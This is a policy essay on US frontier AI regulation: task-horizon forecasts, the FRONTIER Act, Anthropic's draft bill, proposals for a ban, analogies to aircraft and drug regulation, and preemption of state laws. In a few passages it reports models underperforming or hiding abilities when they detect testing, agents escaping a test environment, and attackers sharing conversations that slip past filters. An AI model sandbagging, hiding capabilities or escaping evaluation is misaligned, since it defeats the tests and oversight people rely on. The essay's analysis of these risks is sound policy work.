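A constant gap would not change the hundredfold figure. If real work lagged 33-fold behind the tests but improved at the same rate, it would reach any given level about 18 months later. Naam also found that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. A widening gap counts against the extrapolation, although four months is a short time and staff may give the models harder work as they improve.

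Progress could also speed up. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) now forecasts that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The forecast changed after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with AI causing most of the speedup. METR's range was wide, from 1.3 to 3 times. If the doubling time fell to three months, the two-year rise would be about 250-fold.

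### Why task length does not measure danger

Even a correct forecast of task length would not show how dangerous AI will be. A hundredfold rise in task length doesn't mean a hundredfold rise in risk, and the same proportional rise may represent different amounts of progress depending on the starting point. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

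Horizons also differ between kinds of work. METR (2026) found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at and using a computer screen than for software tasks. None of METR's tests at the time involved working with other people, which most months-long projects require. A long horizon in programming is therefore weak evidence that a model could help someone grow a virus in a laboratory.

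The 50 percent success rate is also a poor measure of danger, because a model can become useful to attackers well before a hospital could rely on it. METR notes that some tasks are worth automating only if AI succeeds at least 98 percent of the time, but a criminal who can try again after a failure needs a much lower success rate. If each attempt has a 10 percent chance of success, 22 independent attempts give a 90 percent chance of at least one success.

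Legislators would do better to look at tests of specific dangers, where results can change abruptly. A smooth curve of task lengths would not have shown when models would start to beat AISI's Zero Energy test.

### Anthropic's change of position

Anthropic changed its position on timing within about a year. In 2025 it supported transparency laws, and in June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory tests and for giving the government the power to block unsafe models.

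Amodei explains the change with the Collingridge dilemma. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic expected serious dangers but did not know what form they would take or how best to test for them. It concluded that companies should first disclose their safety practices, and that legislators could later use the resulting evidence to write precise rules. He now thinks that "the risks are clearly here", and his main evidence is the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model.

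His proposal would require models above a compute threshold to undergo outside testing for the four dangers most proposals name. He compares this to aircraft certification and says stricter measures may become necessary later.

A sceptic could point out that Mythos is good evidence for only one of the four dangers, hacking. Amodei writes only that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from AI acting on its own "may not be far behind". By his earlier standard of waiting until a danger has a definite shape, the case for compulsory tests was much stronger for hacking than for the others. The attack on Hugging Face a month later made his concern about AI acting on its own look better founded, though it isn't evidence of biological risk.

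The transparency laws also contributed little to the change. California's had been in force for only five months, and Amodei relies on Anthropic's experience with its own model, not on anything companies had reported under the law. His plan to start with disclosure and write precise rules later therefore remains largely untested.

Anthropic may also have had a commercial motive. It had dropped its own pledge to pause four months earlier, and compulsory tests would make rivals pay for precautions that it already takes. The tests could be a good idea whatever its motives. But Anthropic never said in advance what evidence would change its position, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it was following the evidence or its interests.

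### Deciding in advance what evidence will count

A law passed before the evidence is complete can state in advance which test result will trigger which duty. If models never reach the threshold, the duty never applies, so people who disagree about how fast AI will improve can still agree on the rule. Bommasani and colleagues recommended such if-then rules for this reason in 2025.

The EU's Code of Practice contains part of this idea. Zhang and colleagues explain that it requires developers to define risk tiers by what a model can do, including at least one tier that no current model has reached, and to estimate when their models will reach it. A voluntary Chinese framework, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI, has "yellow lines" that call for more protection and "red lines" that can stop development or release.

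Capability triggers are only as reliable as the tests behind them. A model may perform below its ability when it detects a test, and a developer that wants to avoid a duty can test less thoroughly. Tests may also give warning too late. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it roughly triples between tests held six months apart, and an ability like Astra's can appear within a single generation of models.

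### Making rules easier to correct

An expiry date makes a law lapse unless the legislature renews it, which limits the harm from an early mistake. It works well only if legislators look at the evidence when the date arrives. The US Congress repeatedly renewed several surveillance powers from the 2001 Patriot Act, often close to the deadline. In the autumn of 2025, during a government shutdown, it let a widely supported law on sharing information about cyberattacks lapse, then revived it temporarily. An AI law could similarly lapse during an unrelated political fight, and companies that expect it to expire may put off spending on compliance.

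A legislature can set the goal in law and let an agency or standards body write and update the technical details. This approach worked well for the genetic research rules of the 1970s. But delegation gives power to people whom voters cannot remove, and companies may have more influence over a technical committee than over a public vote. Delegation can also be slow. The EU postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems partly because the technical standards were not ready. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges need not defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, so Congress would have to spell out what the agency may decide.

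Information-gathering rules do the least damage if the feared danger never appears. They can also counteract a bad incentive that Casper and colleagues describe. Lawyers often advise companies not to write down dangers, because a plaintiff could use the documents in court. A legal duty to assess and record risks makes that advice harder to follow.

A government may not get the information it needs, or be able to interpret it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows both problems. Anthropic gave METR unusually good access and let it publish its main conclusions freely, but removed from the published version most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern if speed is part of the danger. A law could give a regulator the full version in confidence,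 though outsiders still could not check the regulator's conclusions. Even METR, which saw the full evidence, found that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

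## Which rules the argument supports

The claims in the case for regulation support different rules, so someone can accept one claim without accepting every proposed rule. AI's wide reach mainly supports duties on the hospitals, lenders and employers that use it, because the regulators of those sectors know what harm a mistake can do. It also supports disclosure and compulsory incident reports, because one faulty model can fail in thousands of places and nobody at any one of them would see the pattern. Wide reach does not by itself justify requiring a permit before release.

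Catastrophic risk is a reason for rules stronger than disclosure. Disclosure helps people avoid a careless company or sue it, which is little use against a harm that nobody could compensate for or undo. This risk supports requiring tests before release and letting officials block a model's release. Officials need both because they must be able to act on a dangerous test result, and without tests they would have to guess which models to block.

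The argument from competitive pressure supports rules that bind all rivals at once, because a company that is careful alone may lose to a less careful one. Who a rule covers and when it takes effect therefore matter as much as what it requires. If a law exempted a well-funded newcomer because it had no revenue yet, the other companies would have the same reason to hurry as before.

Outsiders often could not tell whether AI companies had kept their voluntary commitments, which supports outside audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for rigorous third-party assessment of safety and security practices at the leading companies. But a company audited against its own promises can still weaken them, and preventing that requires a standard set by someone else.

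### The main proposals in Washington

The most developed bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. The bill contains the core of their earlier draft, the Great American AI Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in committee. Anthropic published a framework in June and circulated a draft bill in October, which Politico obtained. Amodei set out five principles for legislation in November. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, July 2026) compares Amodei's ideas with plans from Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

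| Proposal | Who is covered | Who tests | Who can stop a model | Ground for stopping it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | Models above 10²⁵ operations from companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending | The developer, with a review by an independent evaluator | The government | Significant risk of catastrophic harm |
| FRONTIER Act | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties for bigger spenders | Licensed outside organisations, for the largest developers | The Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk |
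| Anthropic's draft bill | Frontier developers | Registered evaluators, whom the developer may pay | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | Foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries |
| Amodei's principles | Frontier developers | Government agencies or organisations they license | The government | Unacceptable risk to the public |
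| Hassabis's standards body | The most powerful models | Independent outsiders | The standards body | A finding that the model is too dangerous |

The FRONTIER Act sorts developers into three tiers. Any developer above the compute threshold must report incidents and publish a report on each new model. A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. One with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must also retain a licensed "independent verification organisation". *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), a commentary from the Canary Institute, estimates that the top tier contains about five companies.

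These verification organisations would do more than Illinois's auditors. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), they would judge whether the developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would also discourage leniency, because an organisation would lose its licence if models it had verified fell short of this standard, unless it had reported the fault and the developer had failed to fix it.

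Anthropic's October draft provides no such licence. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports critics' complaint that evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI warned that evaluators would then compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. The draft forbids payment that depends on the result, but a developer unhappy with an evaluation could still hire a different evaluator the next year. Credit rating agencies had the same incentive to be lenient before the 2008 financial crisis, because the banks that sold risky securities paid for the ratings.

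The draft would also make it harder for the government to stop a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could issue an order and defend it afterwards, whereas the draft would require the Commerce Department to persuade a judge first. Anthropic has some reason to distrust officials. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) recounts that the summer's export controls on two of the company's models followed "a whirlwind series of phone calls". Quartz reports that the government had also put Anthropic on a national security blacklist after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Requiring a judge's approval would protect developers from that kind of pressure, but it would also delay action against a reckless developer until the hearing was over.

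Anthropic has moved back and forth on what level of risk should justify blocking a model. The June framework, as Amodei and his company summarised it, asked for power over models that pose a "significant risk" of catastrophe. The October draft narrowed this to an imminent risk, although a spokesperson said the draft represented the June proposals. Six weeks after the leak, Amodei's principles used the broader phrase "unacceptable risk". The wording matters because an unreleased model rarely poses an imminent danger in the ordinary sense.

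Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out the principles:

1. Developers assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or begin using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Every frontier model goes through mandatory outside testing, and the government can block its release, training or internal use.
3. Embedded evaluators get roughly the access that employees have.
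4. A "speed limit", such as a waiting period between models, prevents AI systems from improving themselves without people.
5. The law moderates how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

The fifth principle goes furthest and is the hardest to write into law, because a legislature would need an agreed measure of capability. METR's time horizons, for example, differ by up to a factor of 100 between kinds of work.

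In the Senate, Majority Leader John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have been negotiating a different kind of law. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) describes a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer is taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The negotiators also wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A duty of care can adapt to new dangers without a new statute, but nobody knows what counts as reasonable until an official or a court decides. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that insiders saw it as the only bill with a chance before 2027. By 29 September the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall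 out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

Between those two reports, twenty organisations wrote to the Senate's leaders about what they consider the minimum for any federal law. Their letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), calls for mandatory independent audits and for binding safety standards set by the government, not the companies. It does not specify what the standards should be. The signatories range from Consumer Reports to the conservative Institute for Family Studies, so support for binding standards extends well beyond groups that specialise in AI.

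### Standards bodies and supervised self-regulation

Hassabis wants a standards body whose tests would be voluntary at first and mandatory later. Starting with voluntary tests gives the body time to learn which tests work before failing one can cost a company billions of dollars. But the companies that most need testing can stay out during the voluntary stage. The plan would be much stronger if a law set the date when the tests become mandatory, because otherwise the second stage would depend on winning another political fight.

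OpenAI's June blueprint proposed "reverse federalism", in which Congress turns recent and pending state laws into a national one (Khan, 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). In September the company again asked for national rules that would apply to the whole industry. Starting from state laws would make a bill easier to pass, but those laws set no safety standard, so copying them would add little beyond wider coverage.

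Thomas's version of FINRA for AI would let the industry write its own rules under federal supervision. FINRA can fine or expel a brokerage, and a federal agency must approve FINRA's rules. An AI body with the same powers could hire at industry salaries and update its tests faster than Congress could. But FINRA supervises thousands of firms, none of which can dominate it, while three or four companies would provide most of an AI body's money and expertise, so the federal supervisor would need enough staff of its own to reject a weak rule.

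### A pause or a ban

Some people think testing comes too late. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, wants to ban superintelligence and imprison for 20 years any developer who breaks the ban, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Superintelligence here means AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work, though the president uses the word more broadly. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban until scientists broadly agree that such AI can be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it.

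Supporters of a ban argue that testing works only if it reveals the danger while people can still act. A system much more capable than its evaluators might pass the test by hiding what it can do, or escape during the test, as OpenAI's agents did in July. The law would then have to prohibit such a system before anyone builds it. Supporters add that a halt on the largest training runs would be easier to enforce than a rule that requires judging each model, because inspectors can count chips but cannot yet determine a model's intentions.

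A ban would also cost less than a general pause, because developers could keep improving models that fall short of superintelligence.

The main difficulty with a criminal ban on superintelligence is drafting it. Developers need a definition they can apply in advance, and nobody can say what score or ability marks the start of superintelligence. A cap on training computation is precise, but it becomes outdated as methods improve. Suppose the danger begins at 10²⁷ operations today, and better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. A cap of 10²⁶ would be too high in a little over two years, and the government would have to keep lowering it. A purely American ban would also leave Chinese developers free to continue.

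Whether the case for regulation supports a ban depends almost entirely on loss of control, the danger with the least direct evidence. People who think loss of control is likely, and that no test could detect it in time, have good reason to want a ban. Others have better reason to support the July petition, which calls for building the tools for a verified slowdown now and deciding later whether to use them. Amodei's speed limit is a narrow version of a ban, since it would restrict self-improving AI before any test had shown a particular system to be dangerous.

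Many people who want a halt also support weaker rules. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international agreement to stop developing superintelligence, signed the coalition's letter to the Senate. An older Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is also close to a licensing system. According to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, it would bar developers from deploying any system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations unless they took part in an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy. Violators would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

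### The case for lighter rules

People who want less regulation disagree among themselves. Londono, at the Cato Institute, sees the White House accord as mostly a step forward. Bailey, at the American Enterprise Institute, accepts mandatory transparency but not prescriptive rules. Supporters of sector-specific law would leave AI to existing regulators.

Opponents share a strong argument against most of the bills in Congress. If nobody can measure whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, the official in charge decides what a legal duty to meet that standard means. Computer crime laws, product liability and the ban on deceptive claims are less ambitious, but companies and judges already know how to apply them.

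The companies' conduct also gives this side some support. When Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, no law required it to.

Relying on such restraint protects the public only if every developer shows it. Stanton quotes Amodei's warning that "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public. Liability would not deter a company that would owe far more after a catastrophe than it is worth, and sector regulators have no authority over an unreleased model. Lighter rules work well for AI's ordinary harms, but relying on them to prevent a catastrophe means accepting the risk that a capable developer will be reckless. That can be reasonable for someone who thinks such a catastrophe is very unlikely.

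### What aviation and medicine regulators can measure

Amodei compares frontier models to cars, medicines and aircraft because all are essential to the economy but can kill many people if badly designed. The comparison is a good argument for having a regulator, but it leaves out how much more the Federal Aviation Administration can measure than an AI regulator can.

An airliner's wing must withstand 1.5 times the largest load expected in service, and engineers can test this by bending a real wing. For failures that would destroy the aircraft, the target is about one in a billion flight hours. That is too rare to check with test flights, so engineers measure how often the parts fail and calculate the risk to the aircraft from those rates. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours.

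Medicines are less predictable, so regulators rely on trials. If none of the 3,000 patients in a trial has a particular side effect, its true rate is probably below one in 1,000. Trials miss rarer or slower harms. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, but its maker withdrew it in 2004 after a long trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes.

AI evaluators can measure whether a model completes a given task under given conditions, as AISI did with Zero Energy. They cannot yet turn that result into a probability of catastrophe, because the probability also depends on who wants to attack, what defences they meet and what other tools they have. A model's failure at a task is weaker evidence than a success, since a better prompt or more attempts might have worked. Some models can also recognise that they are being tested, a problem engineers don't face when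 they test an aircraft wing.

Large numbers of tests help less than they seem to, because attackers search for a conversation that works and then share it, rather than picking conversations at random. An evaluator who ran three million ordinary conversations with a model and found no dangerous answer could conclude that the rate is below one in a million, but only for ordinary conversations.

Multiplying failure rates, as aircraft safety calculations do, gives the wrong answer when defences are not independent. Two filters that each miss one dangerous request in 100 would together miss one in 10,000 if their mistakes were unrelated. If the same trick gets past both, they might still miss one in 100.

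A law's power to block a model should depend on something evaluators can observe. For example, two laboratories can both test whether a model breaks into a test network with its public safeguards switched on, then compare their results. The FRONTIER Act's comparison of benefits and catastrophic risk resembles the one drug regulators make, but it lacks the trial data that makes theirs credible. Observable triggers are imperfect too, because developers can train models for a known test.

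Regulation can begin before good measurements exist. The United States began certifying aircraft in 1926, long before anyone could calculate failure rates. Regulators learned much of what they know from crashes, an approach that is acceptable only if society can survive the accidents.

Aviation also shows the danger of letting companies help certify their own products. The FAA delegated much of its certification work on the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing employees and did not fully understand the plane's new flight control system. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. Evaluators paid by an AI developer are more independent than its employees, but they have a similar reason to avoid reporting bad news.

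AI regulators could adopt accident investigation almost immediately, because it does not require predicting risk. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes and has the power to demand evidence. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the FRONTIER Act requires developers to report incidents but gives nobody the power to investigate them. An earlier board for investigating cyberattacks was modeled on the NTSB but was not established by statute, and a departmental memo abolished it in January 2025, halfway through an investigation.

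### One release under four regimes

Suppose a developer finds, four weeks before a planned release, that its new model can help with serious cyberattacks. With safeguards off, the model breaks into defended company networks in eight out of ten attempts. The safeguards stop most but not all malicious requests, and improving them would take three months. A rival is about to launch a similar product.

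| Regime | Who learns before release | Who decides | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure only | The developer | The developer | Defenders may learn no sooner than attackers |
| Voluntary review | The government, if the developer takes part | The developer | A reckless developer stays out |
| Mandatory testing, no veto | The evaluator and the government | The developer | The developer may release anyway |
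| Mandatory testing with a veto | The evaluator and the government | The government, subject to the courts | Officials can be wrong, slow or biased |

Under a rule that required only disclosure, the developer would publish a report when it released the model. Its safety framework might forbid the release, but the developer could revise the framework first. Hospitals and software companies would start repairing their systems on the day criminals got access to the model.

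Voluntary review works much better if the developer cooperates. The June executive order suits this example because it concerns hacking, and trusted partners could fix their software before the public release. But the rival's launch gives the developer a reason to skip the review. A company willing to release the model in this state is also the least likely to ask for the government's opinion.

With compulsory testing, the government learns of the danger whether or not the developer wants it to, and can warn the operators of power grids and banks. If the developer released the model anyway, victims would have strong evidence that it knew of the danger. This would deter most large companies, but it would do less to deter a small one with few assets. And if the developer published the model's weights, it could not reverse a bad decision.

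A veto lets the government enforce the delay. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verification organisation that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce. The secretary could then suspend the model for 45 days with a provisional order and for another 90 with a final one, which is enough for the three-month repair. Under Anthropic's October draft, the department would first have to convince a judge that the danger was imminent, and the developer could argue that nobody had yet planned an attack.

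Officials with a veto can make mistakes even when they act in good faith. Suppose they review 200 models over ten years, and 10 are truly dangerous. If their tests catch 90 percent of the dangerous models and wrongly flag 10 percent of the safe ones, they will block 9 dangerous models and 19 safe ones. Blocking all 28 for 45 days would cost about $35 billion if each model would have produced $10 billion of value a year. That is worthwhile if each block of a dangerous model prevents more than about $3.8 billion of damage, which is less than the $10 billion of damage the NotPetya cyberattack did. A short block with a chance to correct the problem can therefore pay for itself despite many mistakes, but an indefinite one might not.

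Most of the improvement in this example comes from compulsory testing, because it gets the information to people who can use it. The veto helps only when a developer would release a dangerous model despite a bad result. That may be rare, but the harm would be greatest then. None of the four regimes stops a foreign developer from releasing an equally capable model a few months later.

### Models used only inside the company

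All four regimes apply around the time of release, but a model can do harm before then, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. A thief could also steal an unreleased model, and a developer could use one to automate its own research. The public usually cannot use the most capable systems.

A veto that covered only release could make this problem worse. A developer barred from releasing its best model would still have a strong reason to use it internally, where it could speed up work on the next one.

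The proposals differ in how far they cover companies' internal use of AI. Anthropic's June framework concentrates on deployment, while Amodei's November principles would also allow training and internal use to be blocked. The coalition's letter asks for models to be examined before both internal and external deployment. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to report catastrophic risks from internal use and would let the secretary suspend that use. *Congress moves at tech pace* interprets the bill as requiring developers to report any escape from a test environment as a loss of control, even if nobody is harmed. On that reading, OpenAI would have had to report the July attack within 72 hours, which the state laws might not have required.

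But a regulator has no launch date to watch for, and developers may try out new versions of a model every week. Requiring approval for each version would nearly stop research. It would be more practical to require a risk assessment at fixed points, such as the start of a large training run or the first time staff let a model act on the company's systems without supervision.

The regulator also depends on someone inside a company to notice when it has skipped a step. Embedded evaluators or employees could do that. The FRONTIER Act lets members of the public submit reports, but it drops the June draft's whistleblower protections, so an employee who reported their company could lose their job.

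The bill's early warning is weakest for developers outside the top tier. Only verification organisations have a duty to refer an imminent danger to the secretary, and only the largest developers must hire them. A smaller company's internal model could be just as dangerous, but nothing obliges the secretary to act on the company's incident report.

### The dispute over preemption

Even people who agree on what a federal law should require disagree about whether it should override state laws. A federal law can allow states to set stricter rules or forbid them from doing so, and environmental law has examples of both.

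The case for a ceiling is that a developer cannot easily make one version of a model for Illinois and another for Texas, so the strictest state can in effect regulate the whole country, although most Americans have no vote there. Conflicting deadlines and audits also add costs without adding safety. The three state laws are similar so far, so this complaint is more about future laws. A pending Massachusetts bill would require outside evaluations every four months. Anthropic supports it, while OpenAI has asked the state to follow Illinois's approach instead, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

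Opponents of preemption fear that Congress will replace state laws with a weaker national one and then do nothing for years. In the United States, only state legislatures have acted on frontier AI, so removing their power to do so would also remove the pressure on Congress. Hashim, in *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*, argues that each new state law strengthens safety advocates in federal negotiations. Some conservatives also object to preemption. The Washington Examiner reported that Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called it a "non-starter".

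The House bills have moved towards the critics by narrowing their preemption of state law. The June draft would have overridden state rules on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thought its preemption made it worse than nothing as written. The FRONTIER Act limits preemption to outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. States could still protect children and regulate businesses that use AI, but the Act's sponsors intend it to displace the California, New York and Illinois laws.

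Anthropic said in June that Congress should override state laws only with a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework. Its October draft would override state laws on the same three subjects as the FRONTIER Act. In exchange, the draft offers a power to block models, but its critics consider that power weaker. Anthropic has since told lawmakers that the draft's wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and that the company will rewrite it.

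The details of preemption matter more than the principle. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the FRONTIER Act does not tie preemption to the federal duties that replace state law. If a court struck down the federal transparency rules, for instance on free speech grounds, the ban on state rules could survive, and nobody would have to disclose anything. One sentence in the bill could prevent this. Congress could also let preemption expire unless it updated the federal standard, so that a rule written for today's models would not block better state rules a few years later.

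A narrow ceiling on state rules is justified if the federal law does more than the state laws it replaces. The FRONTIER Act arguably does, because no state has licensed evaluators or the power to suspend a model. A federal law that only copied the states' disclosure rules would stop states from going further and add little.

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and a spokesperson for their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, has said AI will be a top priority. Experts Stanton interviewed disagree about what will follow. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects the president to veto any regulation that passes, while Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks Republicans may now be willing to cooperate. If Cohen is right, the states will continue to write the binding American rules for frontier models, with no federal law to preempt them.
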